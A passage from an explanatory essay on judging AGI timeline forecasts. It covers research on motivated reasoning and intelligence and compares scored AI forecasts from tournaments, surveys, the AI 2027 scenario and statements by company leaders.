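A listener who puts m for AGI dates between 0.5 and 0.9 should give a company head's "soon" a likelihood ratio between about 1.1 and 1.6, with a higher m giving a lower ratio. If he had thought there was a 10% chance that AGI was near, he would raise it to between 11% and 15%. Some people become more sceptical about AGI each time an executive with shares to sell says it is near. They overcorrect, because a motive to say "soon" can at most make the statement worthless as evidence.

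## Whether intelligence protects people from rationalising

People who gain from predicting an early date for AGI may sincerely believe the prediction because they have talked themselves into it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence in a way that favours the conclusion one wants. Many AGI forecasters are exceptionally intelligent, which might protect them. However, many people argue that intelligence makes motivated reasoning worse, because clever people are better at defending false conclusions.

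That reply mixes up three claims. The weakest is that intelligence does not reduce bias, so clever people favour the evidence they like about as much as anyone else. A stronger claim is that intelligence increases bias. The third is that intelligent people just think of more arguments for their own side, which would make them harder to beat in a debate but would not necessarily make their beliefs less accurate.

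### The skin cream and the gun ban

The best-known evidence that intelligence increases bias comes from an experiment that Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, carried out on 1,111 American adults. Some of the participants read about a trial of a new skin cream and saw these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
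| Patients who did not | 107 | 21 |

They then had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or worse than people who didn't. About 75% of the patients who used it got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the cream seems to have done harm. Many people instead conclude that it works, because 223 is much larger than 75, or than 107. The researchers chose the numbers so that both comparisons would give the wrong answer.

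Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows now showed whether cities had banned people from carrying concealed handguns, and the columns showed whether crime had fallen or risen. In both versions, the researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, which reversed the correct answer. They also asked about participants' politics and tested their numeracy, which combines skill with numbers and a habit of thinking about them carefully.

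Most participants (59%) got the problem wrong. In the skin-cream version, numerate people did better and politics made no meaningful difference. In the gun-control version, liberals did better when the table showed that the ban had reduced crime, and conservatives did better when it showed the reverse. Kahan and his colleagues measured how much more often people found the correct answer when it suited their politics. The gap was 25 percentage points among people who had got three numeracy questions right and 45 among those who had got seven right. The 20-point difference between these gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could have been quite small.

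Kahan and colleagues think numerate people used their skill selectively. Suppose a conservative glances at the table and thinks it shows that the gun ban increased crime. He likes that answer and stops there, even if he could have done the arithmetic. If his first impression is that the ban reduced crime, he looks again, and if he is numerate he finds the mistake. A less numerate conservative may also want to look again, but is less likely to find it.

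On this account, numeracy doesn't make people better at defending false conclusions. When the correct answer suited their politics, numerate conservatives found it 21 percentage points more often than less numerate ones, and numerate liberals 32 points more often. When it didn't, the advantage was only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, both within the margin of error. Numeracy therefore widened the political gap without making either side less accurate. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024), a philosophical analysis of this explanation, concludes that it involves "plenty of motivation to reason, but no motivated reasoning". People reason well when they recheck an answer they dislike, and their mistake is failing to recheck the answers they like.

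### What other researchers found

The first attempts to repeat the experiment seemed to support its result. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, list four that they counted as successes. Kahan and Peters ran one of these with 1,596 people, and another tested 504 Australians using climate change as the topic.

Their own experiment, on 746 mostly British people, turned out differently. It replaced the gun ban with a stricter immigration policy that might increase or reduce radicalisation, and participants first spent about ten minutes researching their topic online. They again did better when the correct answer suited their outlook, but the more numerate participants were no more polarised than the rest. On its own this is weak evidence against Kahan's result, because a sample of 746 could easily miss a moderate effect.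 The researchers had planned to recruit 1,600 people but ran out of money.

Ballarini and Sloman had already reported a failure to replicate in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*. Kahan objected strongly in an email to them, which appears in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018). He complained that they had admitted to him privately that their study didn't justify claiming a failed replication, but had left the claim in their published abstract. He and Peters have also argued that small samples of easily recruited volunteers can't settle the question, because they don't represent ordinary Americans.

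Persson and colleagues then repeated the original experiment on a large scale in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), following a plan they had registered in advance. Later researchers describe the results as mixed or inconsistent.

The strongest test so far is *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023). Its 2,355 participants came from a panel designed to represent the American population, which one of the original authors had agreed in advance was representative enough. Each participant saw the original numbers in a table about one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes. People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped them just as much when it didn't.

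On gun control, the topic of the original experiment, the less numerate half of participants appeared more biased. They were 19 percentage points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, compared with 2 points for the more numerate half. Only about a fifth of participants saw this topic, so the difference between the halves could be due to chance. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the original finding that more numerate people are much more biased.

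Stagnaro and colleagues also reviewed other teams' earlier attempts to reproduce the extra bias among numerate people. They name one that did, six that didn't, and three with mixed results. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) reviewed the same literature in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* and similarly concluded that people tend to answer in line with their politics, but that numerate people mostly don't do so more than others.

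Numeracy is only one part of intelligence. *Mind over bias*, a British study by Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026), instead measured cognitive reflection, the tendency to question an answer that comes quickly to mind. Its 504 participants rated 4,963 news messages between them and tended to favour the ones that suited their politics. People who reflected more were probably slightly less biased on political topics. The study also tested people's ability to suppress automatic responses, but those results were inconclusive.

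| Study | Participants | Topic | Were abler people more biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahan and colleagues | 1,111 Americans | Gun control | Yes |
| Connor and colleagues | 746, mostly British | Immigration | No sign of it |
| Stagnaro and colleagues | 2,355 Americans | Five political topics | No |
| Borghi and colleagues | 504 people in the UK | News messages | Probably slightly less |

### Myside bias and the number of arguments

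These experiments mostly tested whether people could read a table. Other psychologists have studied myside bias, the tendency to evaluate or generate evidence in a way that favours one's existing opinion. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak, who have done much of the research on myside bias and intelligence, have found almost no relation between the two.

In one of Stanovich and West's experiments, American students read that a certain German car was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash. About 78% of them thought the United States should ban it. Other students read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, was just as dangerous and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51% thought Germany should ban it. Students who scored above the median for intelligence were just as biased as those who scored below it. Stanovich and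 West also found myside bias in students' opinions on 15 other issues. Smokers, for example, were less willing than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller among the more intelligent students on any of the 15 issues.

Most of these participants were university students, who differ less in intelligence than the general population, so the studies could have missed a modest relation. Intelligence also helps when people know they have to set their opinions aside. For example, if everything that is smoked is good for your health, and cigarettes are smoked, then cigarettes are good for your health. This argument is valid, although its conclusion is false. When researchers tell people to judge only whether the conclusion follows, more intelligent people are better at ignoring what they believe about cigarettes. Participants in the car experiment got no such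 instruction, and people seldom get one in ordinary life.

The idea that clever people come up with more arguments for their own side goes back to David Perkins, who asked people to list arguments about controversial issues. More intelligent people listed more arguments overall, but intelligence made much less difference to how many they listed against their own position. If someone of average ability thinks of four arguments for their side and two against it, a cleverer person might think of eight for and two or three against. The cleverer person would probably win a debate between them, whichever side they were on.

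However, the extra arguments that clever people think of don't always favour their own side. In a later study, Toplak and Stanovich asked students for arguments on both sides of a proposal to make university students pay the full cost of their education. The students gave more arguments for their own side than for the other, but the cleverer ones were no more one-sided than the rest.

The evidence no longer supports the claim that intelligence increases bias. That claim rested largely on one experiment, and the largest and most careful attempt to reproduce its result found no effect. There is much better support for the claim that intelligence doesn't reduce bias, at least when nobody reminds people to set their opinions aside, though a few studies suggest that it may reduce it slightly. Perkins's finding about the number of arguments also has some support, but people who can produce more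 arguments aren't necessarily more biased.

### When people start with different beliefs

Some of what looks like motivated reasoning may be people with different prior beliefs responding sensibly to evidence. For example, someone who has read many studies showing that gun bans reduce crime should be surprised by one that shows the opposite, and is right to wonder whether it is flawed. Someone who has read different studies won't be surprised by the same result.

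This can explain why people check a table more carefully when they dislike the answer. Suppose that a quick reading of the table is right 70% of the time, and that Anna initially thinks there is a 90% chance that the data will show a fall in crime. Her quick reading says that crime rose. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has read it correctly is:

$$\frac{0.1\times0.7}{0.1\times0.7+0.9\times0.3}\approx0.21$$

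Anna has probably made a mistake and would be wise to check. Ben thought there was a 90% chance that the data would show a rise in crime. If he reads the data quickly and finds the rise he expected, he has about a 95% chance of being right, so he has little reason to check. Neither of them cares which answer is correct, but only Anna looks again. An experimenter who knew only their politics might conclude that they were both protecting their side.

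The two explanations are hard to tell apart because people's politics and their beliefs about policies are correlated. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, asked 1,000 American adults what effect they expected before giving them the skin-cream and gun-control problems. Numerate people were no more biased than the rest when the researchers sorted participants by political identity, but they were more biased when the researchers sorted participants by prior attitude. This suggests that numerate people may rely more on what they already believe about the question than on party loyalty. Stagnaro and colleagues, however, found that numeracy made no difference to the effect of prior beliefs either, and that people were still 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, even after allowing for those beliefs.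 Prior beliefs therefore probably explain only some of the bias.

The same problem comes up when people interpret evidence about AGI. Suppose two people read a report on faster AI research, and both think its findings are three times as likely if AGI will arrive within ten years as if it won't. One had given AGI within ten years a 10% chance and should now give it 25%. The other had given it 60% and should now give it about 82%. Their estimates are now further apart in percentage points, although they agree completely about the report and have both reasoned well.

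Different starting points don't excuse every difference in how people treat evidence. If Ben never checks the readings he expects, his mistakes in that direction will stay uncorrected, and he will become too confident if he forgets this. His starting belief may also have come from earlier motivated reasoning. One way to catch this kind of bias, modelled on the car experiment, is to check whether someone would judge the same evidence the same way if it pointed in the other direction. A forecaster who dismisses a benchmark because its tasks are artificial should have been just as dismissive when AI systems were failing it.

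### The bias blind spot

People who know about these biases tend to think they apply mainly to others. Psychologists call this the bias blind spot. In 2012, Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich tested whether intelligent people are less prone to it. They described several well-known biases, such as letting an irrelevant number influence an estimate, and asked participants how likely they and other people were to show each one. Participants mostly thought they were less biased than others. More intelligent participants had, if anything, a slightly larger blind spot.

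Intelligent people may be right to think they are less biased, so West and his colleagues also gave participants problems that would reveal some of these biases. People without a blind spot did no better at avoiding the biases than people who had one.

A well-known AI researcher who says she has thought hard about her own biases and corrected for them should not reassure listeners much, because she would probably say the same if she had failed. She gives better evidence if she can name a result she would have preferred not to believe and show how it changed her forecast. A sceptic who tells her she is rationalising is probably also better at spotting bias in others than in himself.

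### What this means for AGI forecasts

Most of these experiments tested students or members of the public, usually on political questions, and none tested AI researchers or professional forecasters. Many used problems that participants could solve in a minute or two. Applying the results to someone who has studied AI for twenty years therefore takes some guesswork.

There are two reasons to expect less bias about AGI than about gun control. First, an ordinary voter loses nothing by being wrong about whether gun bans reduce crime, but may lose friends by disagreeing with them about it. The head of an AI company who plans for AGI in 2027 could waste billions if it takes until 2045, so he has more reason to get the answer right, though he also gains from saying that AGI is near. Second, Kahan and colleagues stress that few factual questions become signs of group loyalty. Americans don't split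 along party lines over whether antibiotics work, for example. For most people, the date of AGI isn't a sign of loyalty either, but it may be for those whose friends and colleagues all expect AGI soon, or all think the idea is silly.

There are also reasons to expect more bias. Gustafsson and colleagues gave people in the UK a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms had increased support for Islamic extremism. People again tended to give the answer that suited their ideology. Explaining how to do the calculation reduced this bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially. People seem to rely more on what they already think when evidence is hard to interpret, and the evidence about AGI is very hard to interpret. Forecasters can agree about how long a coding task AI can complete, because someone has measured it, and still disagree by decades about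 what that implies for when AGI will arrive.

Even if intelligence doesn't reduce bias, an intelligent person's opinion can still be better evidence. Suppose several people would all like AGI to come soon, and each has to say "soon" or "not soon". The table gives the probability that each would be right if AGI is coming soon and if it isn't. It also gives the probability that a listener who starts at 10% for "soon" should reach after hearing each person's answer.

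| Speaker | Right if AGI is coming soon | Right if it isn't | Listener's estimate after "soon" | Listener's estimate after "not soon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able | 0.55 | 0.45 | 10% | 10% |
| Abler and just as biased | 0.80 | 0.70 | 23% | 3% |
| Abler, but only at finding welcome answers | 0.80 | 0.45 | 14% | 5% |
| Abler, and better at defending false conclusions | 0.80 | 0.20 | 10% | 10% |

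The more able speaker in the second row is as biased as the less able one, since both are 10 points more likely to be right when they like the answer, but the more able speaker's view is still much better evidence. The third row resembles what Kahan and colleagues found for numerate people, and even there ability makes a speaker more informative. Ability stops helping only in the last row, which is unlike anything the experiments found. There, it makes a speaker worse at recognising unwelcome truths by as much as it makes them better at recognising welcome ones.

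The numbers are invented, and they may well overrate clever AGI forecasters. Numerate people do better on the table problem because arithmetic solves it, but no calculation gives the date of AGI, so intelligence may improve forecasts only a little. A clever forecaster could therefore be closer to the first row than to the second.

Sceptics can rationalise too. A researcher who has spent years arguing that language models can't reason has a motive to look for flaws in a study showing that they can. If she is clever, she will probably find some, because nearly every study has them. An enthusiast who reads that an AI system failed a test will just as readily suggest that the testers used it badly. Both may be right. The fact that clever people can rationalise is therefore no reason by itself to prefer late dates for AGI to early ones.

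The suspicion could still apply more strongly to one side. To show this, a critic would need evidence about the people involved, for example that one group keeps changing its standards after the results come in, or that its past forecasts were all wrong in the same direction.

### When to distrust a persuasive argument

Someone who doesn't trust experts' conclusions may read their arguments and judge for themselves. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes how this can go wrong in "Epistemic Learned Helplessness", an essay he first published in 2013. When he was young, he read a book by Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a radically different chronology of the ancient world, and found it obviously correct. He then read the rebuttals and found them obviously correct too. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and this went on for several rounds.

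Alexander stopped trusting Velikovsky's arguments after reading other unorthodox historians. Several were almost as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. If five mutually incompatible theories each convince a reader, at least four of them are false. Alexander concluded that his finding an argument about ancient history convincing was almost no evidence that it was true, and that he should ignore such arguments and stay with the mainstream view.

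His conclusion makes sense in terms of likelihood ratios. Suppose that a skilled writer's argument would convince a lay reader with probability 0.9 if its conclusion were true and 0.8 if it were false. The ratio is only about 1.1, so a reader who gave the conclusion a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to about 11%, however convinced he feels. A specialist who would see through most of the false arguments might be convinced with probability 0.9 if the conclusion were true and 0.2 if it were false. Being convinced should then take her from 10% to 33%, so the same argument can give her a much stronger reason to change her mind than it gives the lay reader.

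Most readers of long arguments about AGI are closer to the layperson. A detailed scenario in which AI automates its own research by 2027 can seem almost inevitable while they are reading it, and a good essay on why language models will never reach AGI can be just as convincing. Readers can test themselves as Alexander did, by reading the best reply to whatever has just convinced them. If they change their minds each time, they should stop treating the feeling of conviction as evidence. They may still have learned about measurements that both sides accept.

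Taking longer over an argument may help a little. In their experiment, Ballarini and Sloman made people consider competing interpretations of the data before answering. Numerate people were then more likely than others to choose a correct interpretation that contradicted their beliefs. For this to help with AGI, a reader would have to be able to tell which interpretation is correct, and often nobody can yet.

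Alexander's advice is also harder to follow for AGI than for ancient history. Someone who ignores Velikovsky can fall back on what nearly all historians believe. There is no such consensus on AGI, since the forecasts of the LEAP experts and the AI Futures Project are decades apart. A reader who distrusts every argument about AGI has only his own starting estimate and the experts' disagreement to go on. That gives him no reason to treat AGI as impossible, and if his starting estimate came from a film or a friend, it may deserve less trust than the arguments he is ignoring.

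Alexander thinks it is good that some people take strange ideas seriously, because otherwise nobody would notice when the mainstream view was wrong. In the early 2000s, his advice to ignore persuasive arguments would have kept most people away from AGI, and the few who didn't follow it turned out to be worth listening to about how far AI could go. The advice is also easy to apply selectively. Someone who accepts clever arguments for a late date but calls every clever argument for an early one suspicious is showing myside bias, and so is someone who does the reverse.

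## How accurate AI forecasts have been

Readers can check how earlier AI forecasts turned out, even if they distrust every argument about AGI. Nobody has a track record of predicting AGI itself, but people have been predicting progress in AI since the 1950s, and researchers have scored a fair number of these predictions for accuracy.

### Early optimism

In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. The website Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists this forecast and several like it. Simon and Allen Newell predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 39. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years.

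Later experts made similar mistakes about single professions. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts this as a miss. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year, but there were none by the end of 2020.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. Their review was more systematic than lists of famous failures, which can't show how often forecasters fail because their compilers went looking for failures. More than a third of the forecasters predicted that human-level AI would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Experts' predictions were much like other people's, and predictions that had already failed were much like those whose dates hadn't yet passed. If people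 say "about twenty years" in every decade, another prediction of twenty years is almost no evidence of when human-level AI will arrive.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The forecasts that researchers have scored since 2022 mostly err in the other direction. That year the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 domain experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute has scored the first 38 questions to resolve. The table, from the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to what happened in AI.

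| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters' forecasts were much further off. The experts had given each of the four results between 2.2 and 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters had. All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so they are largely the same piece of evidence. If we count it once, using the geometric mean of the ratios, someone who trusted the groups equally beforehand would now favour the experts on AI by about 3 to 1. Multiplying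 the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent.

Climate technology, by contrast, progressed more slowly than either domain experts or superforecasters expected. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but they captured only 0.01 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. It is hard to tell from this whether the AI experts understood AI better or whether experts simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field.

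Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, so knowledge or practice clearly helped.

However, individual participants were no more accurate than two very simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The questions were fairly easy for these rules, because many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but there is only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation.

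Trend extrapolation has since done well on another question. The institute had extended a trend line to estimate when AI systems would forecast as well as skilled people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that they probably now do, and that this timing was within the range the trend line had given. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that the best language models still couldn't compete.

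### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

Forecasters don't always underestimate AI. In 2016, 352 researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school essay. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later, after the release of ChatGPT, and judged that the researchers had got the overall pace "just right".

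An analyst at Open Philanthropy examined a tournament with cash prizes on the forecasting site Metaculus and found that whether forecasters had expected too much or too little depended on the type of question. The forecasters had underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. They had overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic measures.

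Critics had also claimed that Metaculus's forecasts on yes-or-no questions about AI were close to chance. The usual measure for such questions is the Brier score, the average squared distance between the forecasts and the results:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-o_i)^2$$

A Brier score averages the squared difference between the probability given to each event and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The disputed Metaculus score was 0.207. Metaculus replied that this was better than a coin flip and that its forecasts robustly beat naive baselines, especially on questions that asked for a number. Someone who says 70% every time and is right 70% of the time scores 0.21, so 0.207 reflects real but modest knowledge.

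### The 2025 AI Digest survey

Forecasts by people who expect AGI soon have also been scored. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked its readers and followers to forecast the coming year, and 421 people did. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, though most of them had five years or less. The research group Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project.

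| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
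| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasts were good for a year of such rapid change, and the errors on benchmarks went both ways. The FrontierMath forecast looks a little more accurate than it should, though, because people were still answering when OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 had already beaten the median forecast of those who answered before the announcement, which means AI passed their forecast for the year before the year began.

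The respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory. OpenAI raised its rating from "medium" to "high" for the risk that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, but the respondents had given this only a 30% chance. They correctly thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting on their own.

The largest error was underestimating revenue. This may be partly because the organisers' starting figure included an OpenAI number from August 2024. The three companies' real total at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling even the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold, which was more than AI enthusiasts expected.

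### The first LEAP results

LEAP began in 2025, so few of its questions have resolved. In its fourth wave, between November 20 and December 20, 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

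This was less dramatic than it sounds. A reader pointed out under the institute's post that the test contained 15 problems, so 33% means the model solved five. The best earlier models had each solved only one, but together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 added two problems to that total. The experts' forecasts were still much too slow, but a gap of two or three problems on one small test shouldn't shift anyone's AGI forecast by five years.

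The panel's forecasts for METR's measure of task length will probably be too low as well. Before the spring 2026 survey closed, AI had nearly reached the length that the median expert expected for the end of the year.

Researchers made their largest error about mathematics. In the December 2024 round of ESPAI, according to Todd, their median estimate for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize Problem about the equations for fluid flow. A researcher with a median of 2054 who thought the chance was the same every year would have given about a 4% chance of a solution within the first 21 months.

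LEAP's experts did better on a similar question, though they answered later and the question was easier. In August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (Murphy and colleagues, 2025) collected forecasts from 277 experts on whether AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems. The median forecast was a 60% chance by 2040. A solution in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, but hardly anyone who gave that probability can have expected one within about a year.

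### *AI 2027* graded by its authors

*AI 2027* includes many dated predictions so that they can be checked later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the scenario's first nine months with what had happened and calculated a pace for each measurable prediction. If the scenario had something happening after six months and it took eight, the pace is 6/8, or 75%.

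Overall, they found that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion. But the best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the scenario's 85%. In July 2026 they raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75%, and in August Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%.

The scenario reaches superintelligence at the end of 2027, 33 months after its publication. At a constant 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take about 51 months (33/0.65), until mid-2029. At 90%, it would take about 37 months, until spring 2028. These estimates assume that the later steps fall behind by the same proportion as the early ones. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted that in February because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

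The forecasters graded their own predictions, and the results depended considerably on the method. They averaged within categories first and then across them. Averaging over individual predictions instead gave a mean of 75% of the predicted pace and a median of 84%, but they preferred the first method even though it made their predictions look less accurate. On METR's measure of coding tasks, progress was 104% of the predicted pace based on a typical run of their model, and 66% based on their published graph, which contained an error. The scenario also assumed faster progress than their median forecasts, so its good record doesn't directly show that those medians are accurate.

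### Todd's comparison

In October 2026 Todd compared how the main groups' forecasts had held up over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it less. He found that company leaders had been a little too optimistic and that *AI 2027* was among the most accurate forecasts. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

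Todd has a stake in the finding that nearly everybody underestimated the speed of AI progress. He writes a newsletter about AGI, and in March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. Many readers accused him of falling for company hype, and the finding would mean they were wrong. However, he also scores his own forecasts, and reports that he underestimated AI progress in both of his clear misses as a LEAP panelist. He expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% that September. He also gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a major mathematical problem by the end of 2027.

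His figures mostly agree with their sources. His 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 matches Epoch AI's 40.7%, and his estimate of 70–90% for *AI 2027* comes from Lifland and colleagues. But he gives 53% for the best LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025, while the Forecasting Research Institute reported 33% around the same time. Both are far above the forecast of 14%. His two FrontierMath scores also come from before and after a June 2026 update, which dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the earlier scores, so the corrections could explain some of the rise from 40% to 94%, though surely not most of it.

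Todd gives two reasons for his errors that probably apply to others as well. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Second, he didn't fully appreciate that test scores can grow by a constant factor. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a year and keeps doubling, it will reach 8% and then 16%, rather than the 6% and 8% you would get by adding two points a year. Scores can't keep doubling all the way to 100%, but because they can double early on, a low score is a bad reason to expect slow progress.

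### Predictions by company leaders

Todd suggests that whatever company leaders say will happen in six months will really take between six and 18. One well-known prediction roughly fits this rule. In March 2025, Dario Amodei said he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took him to mean code at Anthropic, and still doubted that the prediction had come true by the deadline. Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes AI continues to make rapid progress*, had said at the outset that he would bet against it. That September, he estimated that AI was writing about 40% of all new code in general, and 20–25% of production code. Decrypt reported that by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code. Amodei was right about the direction, but the change took far longer than six months.

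Other predictions fared worse. AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of the eleven predictions it tracked by September 2026 and counted four as missed. Besides Hinton's and Amodei's, the misses were Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance. This success rate can't be applied to the whole industry, because the site's anonymous editors chose the "loudest" predictions, which tend to be riskier.

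The verdict on Altman shows how much the grade of a vague prediction depends on who grades it. *AI 2027* similarly predicted that in 2025 AI systems would function more like employees and coding agents would make substantial changes on their own, which Lifland and Kokotajlo graded as fairly accurate. Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, which is due within months, may also be hard to grade. Redwood Research noted that it is unclear whether Anthropic meant the beginning or somewhere in the middle of a range of abilities.

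We also can't learn much about AGI from Todd's rule. Applied to Anthropic's March 2025 forecast of early 2027, it would put the arrival of powerful AI between early 2027 and late 2030. But Todd found the rule in hindsight, using short predictions from a period of rapid progress. Simon's twenty-year forecast still hasn't come true after more than sixty years.

### What missed benchmarks imply for AGI dates

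People who underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks did not necessarily predict too late a date for AGI, since they may not have based that date on how fast they expected benchmark scores to rise.

Imagine a forecaster who, in August 2025, expected AI to solve nearly all of FrontierMath by the end of 2030 and expected AGI twenty years after that. AI reached 94% in September 2026, about five times as fast as she had expected. She could respond in at least three ways:

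- She could keep the gap of twenty years and move AGI from 2050 to 2046.
- She could decide that everything will go five times as fast, which would shrink the gap to about four years and bring AGI to around the end of 2030.
- She could decide that FrontierMath was a poorer sign of general ability than she had thought, and leave AGI at 2050.

Her failed forecast doesn't determine which of these is right. To decide, she needs a view about how benchmarks relate to AGI, which is what people with long and short timelines disagree about. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, who has argued that AGI is decades away. They disagree more about what high scores mean than about how quickly scores will rise.

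Sceptics have good reasons to doubt benchmarks. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that few designers of benchmarks check whether their tests measure the ability they are meant to measure, and that solutions soon leak into the data used to train new models. Even a genuine result may add little new information. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the Olympiad gold revealed little new ability, since an AI system had solved a medium-hard problem from a similar contest a couple of months earlier. Forecasters from 2022 were badly wrong about the gold, but anyone who had kept up with AI had less reason to change their mind in July 2025.

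The 2026 results in mathematics are harder to discount because a model can't have memorised the answer to a problem that nobody had solved. Todd says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new insights, and in mathematics that gap turned out to be small. A sceptic can still reply that mathematics is unusual because a computer can check a proof, while nobody can quickly check a business plan or a medical policy.

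A forecaster who has repeatedly underestimated AI's benchmark scores, revenue and progress in mathematics should probably move her AGI date a little earlier, unless she can explain why AGI is different. But Todd notes that he and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. Those measures are closer to what people mean by transformative AI than any test score is.

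### Short-run accuracy and long-run forecasts

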